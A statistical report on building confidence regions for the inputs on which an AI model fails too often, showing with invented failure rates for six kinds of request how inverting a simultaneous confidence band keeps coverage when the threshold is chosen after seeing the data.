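# Confidence regions for the inputs on which an AI model fails too often, when the threshold is chosen after seeing the data

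## Failure rates that vary across inputs, and the regions they define

An AI model's failure rate is the share of its outputs that count as failures under a stated rule. Failures might be wrong answers to sums or harmful replies. Evaluators estimate the rate by running the model on a set of prompts, labelling each output, and reporting the percentage of failures, usually with a confidence interval. Someone deciding where to add a safeguard, or which users should not get a feature, needs to know the set of inputs on which the model fails too often. Because the evaluator sees only a sample of outputs, this set is uncertain, just as the percentage is, and a confidence region expresses that uncertainty. Statisticians developed such regions for climate maps, brain images and patient data. One construction, which turns a confidence band for the failure rate into regions, keeps its guarantee even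 if the evaluator chooses the failure rate that counts as "too often" after seeing the results.

### What an average hides

In an example with invented figures, an evaluator tests a model on six kinds of request, A to F, using 1,000 independently drawn prompts of each kind and one output per prompt.

| Kind of request | Prompts | Failures | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
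| B | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| C | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| D | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| E | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |
| F | 1,000 | 350 | 35% |

Over all 6,000 prompts, the model failed 870 times, or 14.5%. Only kind D has a failure rate close to that. The average also depends on the mix of requests. If 80% of real requests were of kind A and 4% were of each other kind, the same six rates would average 5.0%, but more than one in three outputs for kind F would still fail.

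Real failures can be far more concentrated than this. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small models on templates for school maths problems, changing the names and numbers to get roughly 100,000 versions of each template. On a template about a juggler's golf balls, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, run at low reasoning effort, came from versions in which 2/7 of the balls were blue. On a template about sweetened coffee, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct came from versions with 1 cup of water, where the model tended to needlessly convert the cup into 16 teaspoons. A failure here means that a majority vote over several runs gave the wrong answer. Voting filters out one-off errors, so failures in single outputs would probably be less concentrated.

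### The failure rate function and the excursion set

The failure rate function, μ(x), is the probability that the model's output counts as a failure when the input is x. The overall average is then a weighted sum of μ(x), with weights equal to how often each input occurs. The threshold, c, is the failure rate at or above which an input counts as failing too often. Together they define the excursion set:

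{ x : μ(x) ≥ c }

An evaluator would like to report this set, but it depends on the true failure rates, which nobody observes, and not on the percentages in the table. Statisticians also call it a superlevel set or an inverse set. Some papers, such as *Spatial Confidence Regions for Piecewise Continuous Processes* (Maullin-Sapey and Telschow, 2025), define it with a strict inequality, which matters only for inputs whose failure rate is exactly c.

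### Three meanings of "the failure rate at x"

The definition leaves open what an input is, and evaluators use at least three answers.

An input may be a single fixed prompt. Language models usually sample their outputs at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and μ(x) is the long-run share of failures over repeated runs. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 outputs per prompt to estimate the expected accuracy on that prompt, which is 1 − μ(x). Even with 100 outputs, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way when the rate is near one half. A prompt with failure rate p produces no failures in N outputs with probability (1 − p)^N, so a prompt that fails 5% of the time will show no failures in ten outputs about 60% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts from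 the resulting problem that prompts with no failures in the same number of outputs can have quite different failure rates.

An input may instead be a cell, which is one of finitely many kinds of input. Its failure rate is the average over prompts drawn from that kind. The rates of A to F are cell rates. A cell with a 10% rate might hold prompts that each fail one time in ten, or some prompts that always fail and nine times as many that never do. With one output per freshly drawn prompt, the number of failures has the same binomial distribution in both cases, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart from such data and does not need to in order to estimate the cell's rate. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a real example of the contrast. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about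 small tables and one about logical fallacies. Results on any single table question were more consistent from run to run than results on a fallacy question, but the table questions differed more from one another.

With cells it also matters whether the tested prompts are a sample or the whole object of interest. NIST separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Every repeat of the test on those problems gives exactly 50%, with no sampling error, but the score would vary between fresh draws of problems. Ye also cites work by Zhou and colleagues on repeated runs of coding tests, in which the usual pooled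 interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) runs its coverage checks for three targets: a single prompt, a fixed bank of 32 prompts and a population of prompts. In the example here, the 1,000 prompts of each kind are a sample, and the target is the failure rate on all prompts of that kind.

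Finally, x may be a list of measured features, such as a prompt's length, its topic or the user's profile. The failure rate function then gives the average rate among prompts that share those features. Few prompts, if any, will have exactly 412 words, for example, so the evaluator has to fit a curve or a regression model, and the estimate at 412 words uses data from prompts of other lengths. *Inverse set estimation and inversion of simultaneous confidence intervals* (Ren, Telschow and Schwartzman, 2022) does this for hospital patients, using logistic regression to estimate the probability of a severe outcome from age, COVID status and use of statins. For language models, *MonitrLLM* (2026) records features that an evaluator might use. In its pilot, users judged 30.0% of their academic conversations to be failures, compared with 21.7% of personal and everyday ones, and failure rates for follow-up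 and single-turn conversations differed by a factor of 2.5.

A failure rate defined through features can vary only with the features the evaluator recorded. An evaluator who recorded the length of the juggling problems but not the fraction of blue balls would probably have found nothing odd at any length. A confidence statement about one type of failure rate also does not carry over to another. For example, the model may well fail on at least 10% of kind D prompts while never failing on most individual D prompts.

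### Coverage at one input and at many

Coverage is the probability that a confidence statement is true over repetitions of the whole evaluation, with new prompts, new outputs and the same calculations each time. It describes the procedure, and we cannot know whether the interval from any one evaluation contains the true rate.

A pointwise interval contains μ(x) with the stated probability, say 95%, at one input named in advance. Now suppose an evaluator computes such an interval for each of 20 kinds of request, using separate prompts for each, so that the intervals hit or miss independently. The probability that all 20 are right is

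0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

The chance that every 95% interval contains its true failure rate is 74% for six kinds of request and below 1% for 100 kinds. These figures come from multiplying the separate 95% chances, which doesn't work for intervals that all come from one fitted model, because their errors are linked. Evaluators look at the worst kinds of request, so one wrong interval in 20 does more harm than it would if they chose kinds at random. Suppose there are 20 kinds, and the AI model's true failure rate on each is just under 10%. Each interval has about a 2.5% chance of lying wholly above the true rate, so in about 40% of evaluations the AI model will appear, with "95% confidence", to fail more than 10% of the time on at least one kind.

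A simultaneous confidence band removes this problem. It consists of a lower curve L and an upper curve U that contain the failure rate function at every input at once with the stated probability:

P( L(x) ≤ μ(x) ≤ U(x) for every x ) ≥ 0.95

*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) defines a band as a set of pointwise intervals widened by a larger multiplier. With 20 independent kinds of input, 99.75% intervals all contain their true failure rates at once about 95% of the time. Under the usual normal approximation, a 99.75% interval uses a multiplier of 3.02 instead of the pointwise 1.96, which makes it about 1.5 times as wide.

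### Which kinds exceed 10%?

Suppose the evaluator sets c at 10%. The excursion set of the observed rates in the table is then D, E and F. This is a reasonable best guess, but it doesn't show how confident to be in each entry.

Kind C is off the list because its observed failure rate is 9%. If its true rate were 10%, which would put it in the excursion set, 1,000 prompts would still produce 90 or fewer failures about 16% of the time. Kind D is on the list because its observed rate is 14%. If its true rate were 10%, 1,000 prompts would produce 140 or more failures less than once in 10,000 evaluations. The evidence for keeping C off is therefore weak and the evidence that D's true rate is at least 10% is very strong, but the list doesn't show how strong the evidence is for either kind.

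The list would also be the same if a tenth of the data gave the same observed rates. D would be on it with 14 failures in 100 prompts, as it is with 140 in 1,000, although a kind with a true rate of 10% produces 14 or more failures in 100 prompts about 12% of the time. Extra prompts do not help with a kind whose true rate is exactly the 10% threshold. Its observed rate will fall below 10% in nearly half of all evaluations, whether the evaluator uses 1,000 prompts or 100,000.

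A statement with coverage needs two regions, an inner one and a larger outer one. The evaluator asserts that every kind of input in the inner region fails too often, and that every kind outside the outer region has a failure rate below the threshold. Both assertions should be true together with the stated probability, which means that the excursion set contains the inner region and lies within the outer one. Kinds in the outer region but not the inner one are undecided.

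The choice of 10% as the threshold also needs justification. At 15% the list shrinks to E and F, and at 5% it also includes B and C. Ren and colleagues raise the same issue for climate maps, where 2°C of warming is a customary benchmark but 1.5°C would be as defensible. They think analysts will almost unavoidably try several thresholds and keep the ones that give the most meaningful results. A threshold chosen after seeing the evaluation data is a post hoc threshold, and a guarantee for one threshold fixed beforehand may not hold for it.

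### Where region methods came from

The statistical literature on such sets began with regions where a probability density is at least c. Qiao and Polonik (2019), in *Nonparametric Confidence Regions for Level Sets*, trace the estimation of these regions to Hartigan's work in 1987. Yu, Schwartzman and colleagues (2025), in *SCoRES*, credit Mammen and Polonik with a general framework for confidence bounds in 2013. Sommerfeld, Sain and Schwartzman (2015), in *Confidence regions for excursion sets in asymptotically Gaussian random fields*, applied the idea to climate maps. They used 29 years of simulated seasonal temperatures from each of two periods to draw nested regions of North America that bound the area projected to warm by more than 2°C, with 90% confidence for that one threshold. Ren and colleagues later found in simulations that the method's coverage fell below the stated level with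 so few years of data. Their own method inverts a simultaneous confidence band and also works for discrete inputs, so they could apply it to patient risk as well as to the climate data. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric confidence sets for cross-sectional and longitudinal neuroimaging*, used the same inversion on brain images to map where cortical thickness is strongly associated with age and with Alzheimer's disease.

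Searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no published work that inverts a confidence band for a language model's failure rate, though they may have missed some. The closest work is *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which verifies one prompt at a time. It explores a model's possible outputs, starting with the most probable, and computes lower and upper bounds on the total probability of those that satisfy a rule. With a threshold of 90%, a prompt is "risky" if the upper bound is below 90%, "safe" if the lower bound is at least 90%, and "open" otherwise. For Qwen3-4B, 103 of 300 code-completion prompts were risky, 54 were safe and 143 were open. These labels match the three verdicts a confidence band allows, but *BEAVER*'s bounds involve no sampling error, and computing them requires the model's next-token probabilities.

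Two other works each have part of the method. Ye bounds the share of problems on which a model's success probability reaches a given level, and the bound holds for all levels at once. It tells an evaluator how many problems pass, but not which ones. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) resamples the test items 20,000 times to build a simultaneous band over languages. The band is for each language's difference from English, but an excursion set would need a band for the failure rate itself.

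## How a confidence band becomes inner and outer regions for every threshold

Once an evaluator has a simultaneous confidence band for the failure rate function, each region takes one comparison per input. Ren and colleagues put an input in the inner region if the band's lower curve L is at or above the threshold there, and in the outer region if the upper curve U is:

inner region = { x : L(x) ≥ c }

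outer region = { x : U(x) ≥ c }

L(x) and U(x) are the lowest and highest failure rates that the band allows at x. An input is undecided when the threshold c falls between them, with L(x) < c ≤ U(x).

Analysts have used part of this rule informally. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that claimed a positive effect wherever the lower curve of a band was above zero, without attaching a probability to the claim. The outer region adds information about where a function is below the threshold, which the lower curve alone can't show.

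### The six kinds of request at 5%, 10% and 20%

Suppose the evaluator has a 95% band that extends 5.2 percentage points on either side of each observed rate. A simple formula gives this margin for six kinds with 1,000 prompts each. For kinds A and B, the lower end would be negative, so the evaluator raises it to 0%. This cannot affect coverage, because no failure rate is negative.

| Kind | Observed rate | Band | c = 5% | c = 10% | c = 20% |
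|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0% to 7.2% | undecided | below | below |
| B | 5% | 0% to 10.2% | undecided | undecided | below |
| C | 9% | 3.8% to 14.2% | undecided | undecided | below |
| D | 14% | 8.8% to 19.2% | inner | undecided | below |
| E | 22% | 16.8% to 27.2% | inner | inner | undecided |
| F | 35% | 29.8% to 40.2% | inner | inner | inner |

At a 10% threshold, the inner region is E and F, and the outer region is B to F. At 20%, the inner region is F alone, and the outer region is E and F. At 5%, the inner region is D, E and F, but the outer region contains all six kinds, so the evaluator cannot clear any of them. Even kind A, with 20 failures in 1,000 prompts, might have a true failure rate of up to 7.2% according to this band.

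Kind D is undecided at 10%, despite very strong evidence that its true rate is at least that high, because this band has the same margin for every kind. That margin has to be wide enough for a kind with a rate near 50%, where counts vary most. A band with narrower margins at low rates would put D in the inner region.

Both regions can only shrink as the threshold rises. With six kinds, they change at only ten thresholds, the nonzero ends of the six intervals, so an evaluator could cover every possible threshold with a list of eleven pairs of regions. Some of those pairs are more informative than the ones in the table. For thresholds above 27.2% and up to 29.8%, the inner and outer regions both contain only F, so no kind is undecided. Above 40.2% both regions are empty, so the evaluator asserts that all six kinds are below the threshold.

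### The inversion theorem

Theorem 1 of Ren and colleagues concerns the probability that the regions are right at every threshold at once:

P( for every c: { L(x) ≥ c } ⊆ { μ(x) ≥ c } ⊆ { U(x) ≥ c } ) = P( L(x) ≤ μ(x) ≤ U(x) for every x )

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The left side is the probability that, for all thresholds at once, the excursion set contains the inner region and lies within the outer one. The right side is the coverage of the band. If the band has 95% coverage, so does the whole collection of regions.

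The proof shows that the two sides describe the same event, as *Simultaneous confidence regions for image excursion sets*, a validation study for brain imaging, notes. This is slightly stronger than showing that their probabilities are equal. In any one evaluation, every region is right if the band contains the true failure rate everywhere, and if the band misses it anywhere, a region is wrong at some threshold.

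**If the band is right, every region is right.** Suppose that L(x) ≤ μ(x) ≤ U(x) for every x, and take any threshold c.

- Let x be an input in the inner region, so that L(x) ≥ c. Since μ(x) ≥ L(x), it follows that μ(x) ≥ c, and x belongs to the excursion set.
- Let x be an input in the excursion set, so that μ(x) ≥ c. Since U(x) ≥ μ(x), it follows that U(x) ≥ c, and x belongs to the outer region.

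Nothing in these two steps depends on which c the evaluator took or how they came to choose it.

**If the band is wrong anywhere, some region is wrong.** Suppose the band misses the true failure rate at a single input x′. The true rate at x′ is then either above the band or below it.

- The band may be too high, with L(x′) > μ(x′). Choose any threshold above μ(x′) and up to L(x′). The lower curve reaches this threshold, so x′ is in the inner region, but its true failure rate is below the threshold.
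- The band may be too low, with U(x′) < μ(x′). Choose any threshold above U(x′) and up to μ(x′). The true failure rate reaches this threshold, so x′ is in the excursion set, but the outer region leaves it out.

The regions are therefore right at every threshold if and only if the band is right at every input.

Suppose kind E's true failure rate is 15%, but its interval runs from 16.8% to 27.2%. At any threshold above 15% and up to 16.8%, the inner region wrongly contains E. At 10%, the regions are right about E, which fails at least 10% of the time, and at 20%, E is undecided. An evaluator who reports only the 10% and 20% thresholds would therefore say nothing false about E, even though the band is wrong. Regions at a few thresholds can thus have higher coverage than the band, and the equality in the theorem requires all thresholds.

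The regions for all thresholds contain the same information as the band. L(x) is the highest threshold at which x is in the inner region, and U(x) is the highest threshold at which x is in the outer region. A reader could therefore redraw all six intervals from the eleven pairs alone.

### A different threshold for each input

An evaluator may want to tolerate fewer failures on medical questions than on requests for jokes, so the threshold becomes a function of the input, c(x). Telschow, Ren and Schwartzman (2023), in *SCoRE sets*, extend the theorem to this case. They classify the failure rate as above c(x) wherever L(x) > c(x), and below c(x) wherever U(x) < c(x). If the band contains the true failure rate at every input, these classifications are correct for every function c(x) at once.

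The proof of the converse is shorter than before. One possible threshold function is the true failure rate itself, c(x) = μ(x). No input has a failure rate above or below its own, so if the assertions are right for this threshold function, no input has L(x) > μ(x) or U(x) < μ(x), which means the band is right everywhere. Allowing the threshold to vary between inputs therefore does not reduce coverage.

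Suppose the evaluator sets a threshold of 5% for kinds A, B and C and 20% for kinds D, E and F. The band then supports the claims that F is above 20% and D is below 20%, and leaves the other four kinds undecided. The evaluator can use the same six intervals without recalculating them, because only the thresholds have changed.

Telschow and colleagues use strict inequalities, whereas the inner and outer regions above use "at or above". Ren and colleagues prove that replacing one with the other throughout does not change the event that all regions are right. At a single threshold, the two versions can differ only if a curve or a failure rate equals the threshold exactly.

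### All the assumptions are in the band

The proof uses only the fact that if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c. It does not require independent prompts, a large sample, or a failure rate that varies smoothly or even continuously across inputs. An input may be a single prompt, one of six cells or a list of features.

Methods built for one threshold usually need much more. Maullin-Sapey and Telschow review them. The typical method moves the threshold up and down by a multiple of the standard error and, for each shifted threshold, keeps the inputs whose estimates clear it. To choose the multiple, the analyst works out how large the estimation error could be along the boundary, where μ(x) equals c exactly. This generally requires a limit theorem for the whole estimated function, with a continuous limiting error, and sometimes conditions that prevent μ from being flat at the threshold. These methods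 don't suit kinds A to F, because there may be no kind with a failure rate of exactly 10%, and then there is no boundary to study.

Maullin-Sapey and Telschow also show that the usual theory fails for the absolute value of an estimated function. An evaluator would need this absolute value to find the prompt lengths at which two models' failure rates differ by at least 5 points in either direction. The error in the estimated absolute difference converges at each length separately, but its limit jumps wherever the true difference changes sign. Maullin-Sapey and Telschow had to develop a new notion of convergence to handle such cases. With a confidence band, a short calculation is enough. If the band for the signed difference runs from l to u at some length, the absolute difference is at least max(0, l, −u) and at most max(−l, u). An interval from −9 to −4 points becomes 4 to 9, and an interval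 from −2 to 5 becomes 0 to 5. The new band is correct whenever the old one is, so its coverage is at least as high, and the evaluator can invert it as before.

However, the inversion cannot correct a band that has too little coverage. If a nominal 95% band contains the failure rate function in only 70% of evaluations, the regions have an all-threshold coverage of exactly 70%. In the other 30%, a region is wrong at one or more thresholds.

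An evaluator can easily produce a band with too little coverage by accident, for example by calculating an ordinary 95% interval for each of the six kinds and inverting those. The resulting regions would have only about 74% coverage over all thresholds, which is the chance that all six intervals are right. Correlated prompts and mislabelled outputs can also lower the band's coverage.

Yu and colleagues, whose R package converts any pair of curves a user supplies, also warn that the regions are only as valid as the band. Many bands approach 95% coverage only as the amount of data grows, and regions derived from them have the same limitation. *Simultaneous confidence regions for image excursion sets* therefore claims only large-sample coverage for its regions, which it derives from such a band. The theorem holds at every sample size, but it guarantees only that the regions have the same coverage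 as the band at that size, which may not be 95%.

### What an evaluator may assert

At the 10% threshold, the evaluator can assert that E and F each fail on at least 10% of prompts of their kind, and that A fails on fewer than 10%. The 95% confidence applies jointly to these assertions and those at every other threshold. The table of verdicts at 5%, 10% and 20% makes eleven assertions, six that a kind is at or above a threshold and five that a kind is below one. In at least 95% of evaluations, all eleven would be true. This is a stronger guarantee than expecting 95% of the assertions to be true, which would allow roughly one error in every 20.

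Ren and colleagues' hospital example can be read similarly. It asks which male patients with five chronic conditions, including diabetes and kidney disease, have more than a 40% chance of intensive care or death. Patients aged 40 to 60 are in the inner region if they have COVID and take no statins, and outside the outer region if they do not have COVID and do take statins. Ren and colleagues put the probability of at least one mistake across all patient types and thresholds at 5%, assuming their regression model is correct.

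The evaluator cannot say with 95% confidence which side of the threshold an undecided input's true rate falls on. Kinds B, C and D are all undecided at 10%, though the evaluator can still report their observed rates of 5%, 9% and 14% as best estimates. An undecided input's true rate may be far from the threshold. B's interval reaches down to 0%, and B is undecided at 10% only because the interval's upper end is 0.2 points too high. Telschow and colleagues find that, with the stated confidence, the undecided inputs include every input whose true value is exactly c, leaving aside cases where an end of the band equals c.

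The evaluator has shown that every kind is below the threshold only if the outer region is empty, not just the inner one. In the example, the inner region is empty at a threshold of 35% because F's lower end is 29.8%. But F is still undecided, and its observed rate is exactly 35%, so the evaluator has not shown that every kind is below 35%.

Yu and colleagues arguably make the opposite error in one of their illustrations. They use data from 209 pregnant women to relate average systolic blood pressure to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and ask at which creatinine levels the pressure reaches 130 mmHg. Their 95% inner region is empty, yet they conclude that a patient with a creatinine level of around 80 would be likely to have a pressure above 130. That conclusion rests on the fitted line alone, because the lower curve of their band stays below 130 at every creatinine level they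 consider.

### Kinds that fail rarely enough, and kinds within a range

Sometimes the evaluator wants a list of inputs on which the model is reliable enough, for instance to decide where to release a feature. This calls for the lower excursion set, { x : μ(x) ≤ c }. The two curves swap roles:

inner region = { x : U(x) ≤ c }

outer region = { x : L(x) ≤ c }

For a limit of 10%, the inner region is A and the outer region is A to D. For a limit of 20%, the inner region is A to D and the outer region is A to E. Ren and colleagues show that these regions, too, are right for all limits c at once exactly when the band is right. Apart from ties, they add no information. The kinds the evaluator can assert to be at or below 10% are those outside the earlier outer region, and the kinds that cannot be at or below 10% are those in the earlier inner region.

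Ranges are more interesting. An evaluator might decide to allow kinds that fail less than 5% of the time, send kinds between 5% and 20% to human review and block the rest. The kinds for review form the set { x : a ≤ μ(x) ≤ b }, with a = 5% and b = 20%. The inner region contains the inputs whose whole interval lies within the range, and the outer region contains those whose interval overlaps it:

inner region = { x : L(x) ≥ a and U(x) ≤ b }

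outer region = { x : U(x) ≥ a and L(x) ≤ b }

In the example, D is the only kind in the inner region, because its interval from 8.8% to 19.2% fits within the range. The outer region contains A to E. The evaluator may therefore assert that D belongs in review and that F does not. The other four, A, B, C and E, are undecided.

The coverage of these regions over all pairs a < b again equals the coverage of the band. If the band contains the true rate μ(x) at every input, then an input in the inner region satisfies a ≤ L(x) ≤ μ(x) ≤ U(x) ≤ b, so its true rate is in the range. An input whose true rate is in the range has U(x) ≥ μ(x) ≥ a and L(x) ≤ μ(x) ≤ b, so it is in the outer region. For the converse, setting b to 100% turns the range into an ordinary excursion set, and the earlier proof applies.

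If a range is narrower than a kind's interval, the inner region can't include that kind. The intervals for C to F are all 10.4 points wide, so none can fit within a range of 10 points. For the range from 10% to 20%, the inner region is empty and the outer region is B to E. To place kinds in narrow risk tiers, the evaluator would need a narrower band, which usually requires more prompts.

### A simulation check

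Ren and colleagues compared the coverage of the band with that of the regions in simulations where they knew the true function. They used a fading wave measured at 200 points in one dimension and a curved surface on a 50 by 50 grid in two. In each run, they generated between 10 and 150 noisy copies of the function, built a 95% band from them using a form of bootstrap, and checked whether the band and the regions were right. They did 5,000 runs for each sample size. For upper and lower excursion sets, they tested 5,000 evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest true values. For ranges, they tested all pairs a < b on a grid with steps of 0.005.

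| Dimensions | Samples | Band | Upper sets | Lower sets | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 94.98% | 95.00% | 95.00% | 95.18% |
| One | 150 | 94.58% | 94.64% | 94.64% | 95.06% |
| Two | 10 | 95.16% | 95.16% | 95.18% | 95.32% |
| Two | 150 | 95.10% | 95.12% | 95.18% | 95.64% |

Across all sample sizes, coverage for upper and lower sets exceeded the band's by at most 0.10 percentage points, or five runs in 5,000. For ranges, it exceeded the band's by 0.16 to 0.64 points. The regions' coverage was never below the band's, as the theorem requires, because the regions are correct in every run in which the band is correct.

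The small gaps come from testing a finite number of thresholds. A band that narrowly misses the true function gives wrong regions only over a very short stretch of thresholds, and that stretch can fall between two neighbouring grid values or beyond the end of the grid. The grid steps for ranges were more than 15 times as long as those for single thresholds, which probably explains why the test missed more violations for ranges.

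Because the equality is a theorem, the simulation mainly checks the software and the bands. The bands did well, with coverage between 94.6% and 96.0% throughout, even with ten samples. The standard error of each figure is about 0.3 percentage points (the paper prints 0.006, or 0.6 points, which is roughly two standard errors). But the noise in these runs was normally distributed, so the figures are weak evidence of how a band would perform on pass-or-fail data from an AI model, especially where failures are rare.

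## Thresholds fixed in advance and thresholds chosen after seeing the data

Some evaluators don't need a guarantee for every threshold. A contract or safety policy may set the limit at 10% before anyone runs the model, so only that threshold matters. Several methods leave fewer inputs undecided in that case, but their coverage holds only if the evaluator fixed the threshold in advance.

### Regions for one preset threshold

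Sommerfeld and colleagues measure how far the estimate at each input, μ̂(x), lies from the threshold, in units of its standard error, se(x):

inner region = { x : μ̂(x) − c ≥ a · se(x) }

outer region = { x : μ̂(x) − c ≥ −a · se(x) }

Inverting a band of the form μ̂(x) ± a · se(x) would give regions of the same form but with a larger multiplier a, because a band's multiplier has to be large enough to cover the largest error at any input. Sommerfeld and colleagues prove that for one fixed threshold c and a large sample, a only has to cover the largest error on the boundary, where μ(x) = c, because in the limit all mistakes occur there. With a 10% threshold, an input with a true failure rate of 30% can end up below the threshold only if its estimate is more than 20 points too low, and the chance of that vanishes as the data grow. If the true rate is almost exactly 10%, an error slightly larger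 than the margin is enough to put the input on the wrong side.

The analyst does not know where the boundary is, so Sommerfeld and colleagues use the boundary of the estimated excursion set instead. They then find a by a multiplier bootstrap. For the climate maps, this means taking each year's residual map (its temperatures minus the fitted ones), multiplying the whole map by a random number from a standard normal distribution, and adding the maps together. The analyst records the largest absolute value on the estimated boundary, repeats this many times, and takes the 90th percentile as a for 90% confidence. Each map stays in one piece, so the simulated errors at neighbouring places are correlated much as the real ones are. (The algorithm as printed searches the whole map, which would give the larger multiplier of a band.)

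In simulations with a stated level of 90%, coverage was 86.2% to 88.7% with 60 observations and 88.9% to 89.9% with 240. Using the true boundary instead of the estimated one made little difference, so Sommerfeld and colleagues suspect that the bootstrap causes the shortfall.

Kinds A to F have no boundary in this sense, but fixing the threshold at 10% still helps the evaluator, because each kind can then be misclassified in only one way. A kind with a true rate of at least 10% can only be wrongly put below the threshold, and a kind with a lower rate can only be wrongly put in the inner region. The evaluator can therefore allow each of the six kinds an error probability of 5%/6, or 0.83%. With 1,000 prompts and a true rate of 10%, the chance of 124 or more failures is below 0.83%, and so is the chance of 77 or fewer. Kinds D, E and F, with at least 140 failures, therefore go into the inner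 region. Kinds A and B, with 50 or fewer, are classified as below the threshold, and C, with 90, is undecided.

The band in the earlier table left B, C and D undecided at 10%. Most of the improvement over that band comes from using a margin suited to rates near 10%, which a better band would also use. Under the normal approximation, the better band requires a multiplier of 2.64, because it can lie above or below each kind's true rate, while a threshold fixed in advance requires 2.39. Fixing the threshold in advance therefore narrows the margin by about 9%, the same reduction that 21% more prompts would give.

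An evaluator could go further and allocate the whole 5% to kinds near the threshold, as Sommerfeld and colleagues do. If only one kind can be close to 10%, the multiplier falls to 1.64 and the undecided range runs from about 8.4% to 11.6%, which still includes C. The evaluator has to judge from the data which kinds are close, and a wrong judgment lowers the coverage.

Telschow and colleagues calculate how much such a gamble can raise the error rate in a linear regression with four coefficients. The analyst wants to know which weighted combinations of the coefficients differ from zero, so the threshold is fixed at zero. A 95% band over all combinations needs a multiplier of about 3.08. If at least one coefficient is not zero, the combinations that equal zero span only three dimensions, and a multiplier of 2.80 is enough. But if all four coefficients are zero, every combination lies exactly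 on the threshold, and the smaller multiplier gives an error rate of about 10% instead of 5%. The analyst cannot be certain which case applies, so Telschow and colleagues suggest judging the risk from the estimated coefficients and reporting it.

*Mixed-Precision GPU Acceleration for Confidence Regions of Spatial Excursion Sets* (2026) is recent work on single thresholds, for maps inferred from incomplete observations. It finds the critical value by simulating many complete maps that agree with the observed data, which takes a lot of computing.

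### A subgroup chosen afterwards, at a threshold chosen beforehand

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug seems to work only for some patients. In *Optimal subgroup selection*, Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021) look for the largest group in which every type of patient has a probability of success at or above a level fixed in advance. The analyst may choose the group after seeing the data, and with probability at least 95% every type of patient in it meets that level. In this report's terms, the method gives an inner region but no outer one.

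The method divides the space of patient features into small cubes. For each cube, it computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the success probability falls below the level somewhere in the cube. It then applies Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest of the m p-values with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff. The cubes that passed before that point form a safe area. The analyst must name a family of simply shaped groups, such as rectangles, in advance. The method picks the group from this family that lies inside the safe area and contains the most patients in the sample.

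Simple shapes make the result easy to state, for example "patients aged 40 to 60 with low blood pressure". An evaluator could use the method to find a range of prompt and conversation lengths in which a model fails at least 10% of the time. The evaluator would need to know in advance a limit on how fast the failure rate can change between similar inputs.

Reeve and colleagues also derive how quickly the selected group can approach the best possible one, measuring the shortfall as the share of the population that the selected group misses. In a simple case with one feature, the worst-case shortfall falls roughly with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data. Medical statisticians have long warned against post hoc observations about subgroups, and the paper presents the method as a formally justified way to make them. The subgroup can be chosen after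 seeing the data, but the threshold must be set beforehand because every cube's p-value depends on it.

### Trying several thresholds

Suppose an evaluator computes preset-threshold regions at ten thresholds, and each pair of regions has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one pair is wrong is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

Regions computed from the same data are not independent, and errors at neighbouring thresholds often coincide. The true figure may therefore be well below 40%, but it could also be as high as 50%. The evaluator then reports the threshold with the most interesting result, which may be a false one because false results are often interesting.

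Suppose the true failure rates of the six kinds equal the observed ones. These rates are far enough apart that at most one kind is close to any given threshold, so a multiplier of 1.64 keeps the chance of error near or below 5% for any threshold fixed in advance. Across all thresholds, however, each kind has a 5% chance that its estimate is so high that the method wrongly puts it in the inner region for some threshold, and a 5% chance that its estimate is so low that the method wrongly puts it below some threshold. The chance that neither error occurs for any of the six kinds is 0.9^6, or about 53%. In the other 47% of evaluations, at least one threshold gives a wrong region, and an evaluator who chooses the threshold after seeing the data may pick that one.

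An evaluator who can list ten candidate thresholds before the test can correct for this by allowing each an error of 0.5%. Ren and colleagues tried this kind of correction on Sommerfeld and colleagues' regions in simulations. In small samples, coverage was below the stated level because the single-threshold method also falls short there. In larger samples, it was above that level. The correction also doesn't account for thresholds the evaluator adds later.

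### Why a band protects any choice of threshold

Let C be the threshold that the evaluator ends up using, which may depend on the data in any way. The argument that the regions for C are right with 95% confidence has three steps.

1. With probability at least 95%, the band contains the true failure rate at every input.
2. Whenever it does, the regions are right at every threshold, by the inversion theorem.
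3. C is one of those thresholds, so the regions at C are right whenever the band is.

The regions at C are therefore right with probability at least 95%. The argument doesn't depend on how likely the evaluator was to pick any particular threshold. Nor does the evaluator have to describe how they made the choice, which is useful because few people could say exactly what they would have done with different data.

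The 5% limit on errors holds even if an adversary chooses the threshold. Suppose the adversary knows all the true failure rates, sees the band and tries to pick a threshold whose region is wrong. If the band is right, the regions for all thresholds are right, so the adversary fails. If the band is wrong anywhere, then by the inversion theorem some threshold has a wrong region, and the adversary finds it. The adversary therefore succeeds exactly when the band is wrong, which happens in at most 5% of evaluations.

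The same reasoning covers any number of thresholds. An evaluator can publish the band and let a regulator read it at 5% and a customer at 20%, and with 95% confidence neither will draw a false conclusion from the regions. Telschow and colleagues' result extends this to a threshold function c(x) chosen after seeing the data. If the evaluator decides after the test that kind D is sensitive and the model should fail on it less than 5% of the time, D's interval of 8.8% to 19.2% shows that the model fails too often by that standard. Someone who sets D's limit at 20% can also conclude that the failure rate on D is below that limit.

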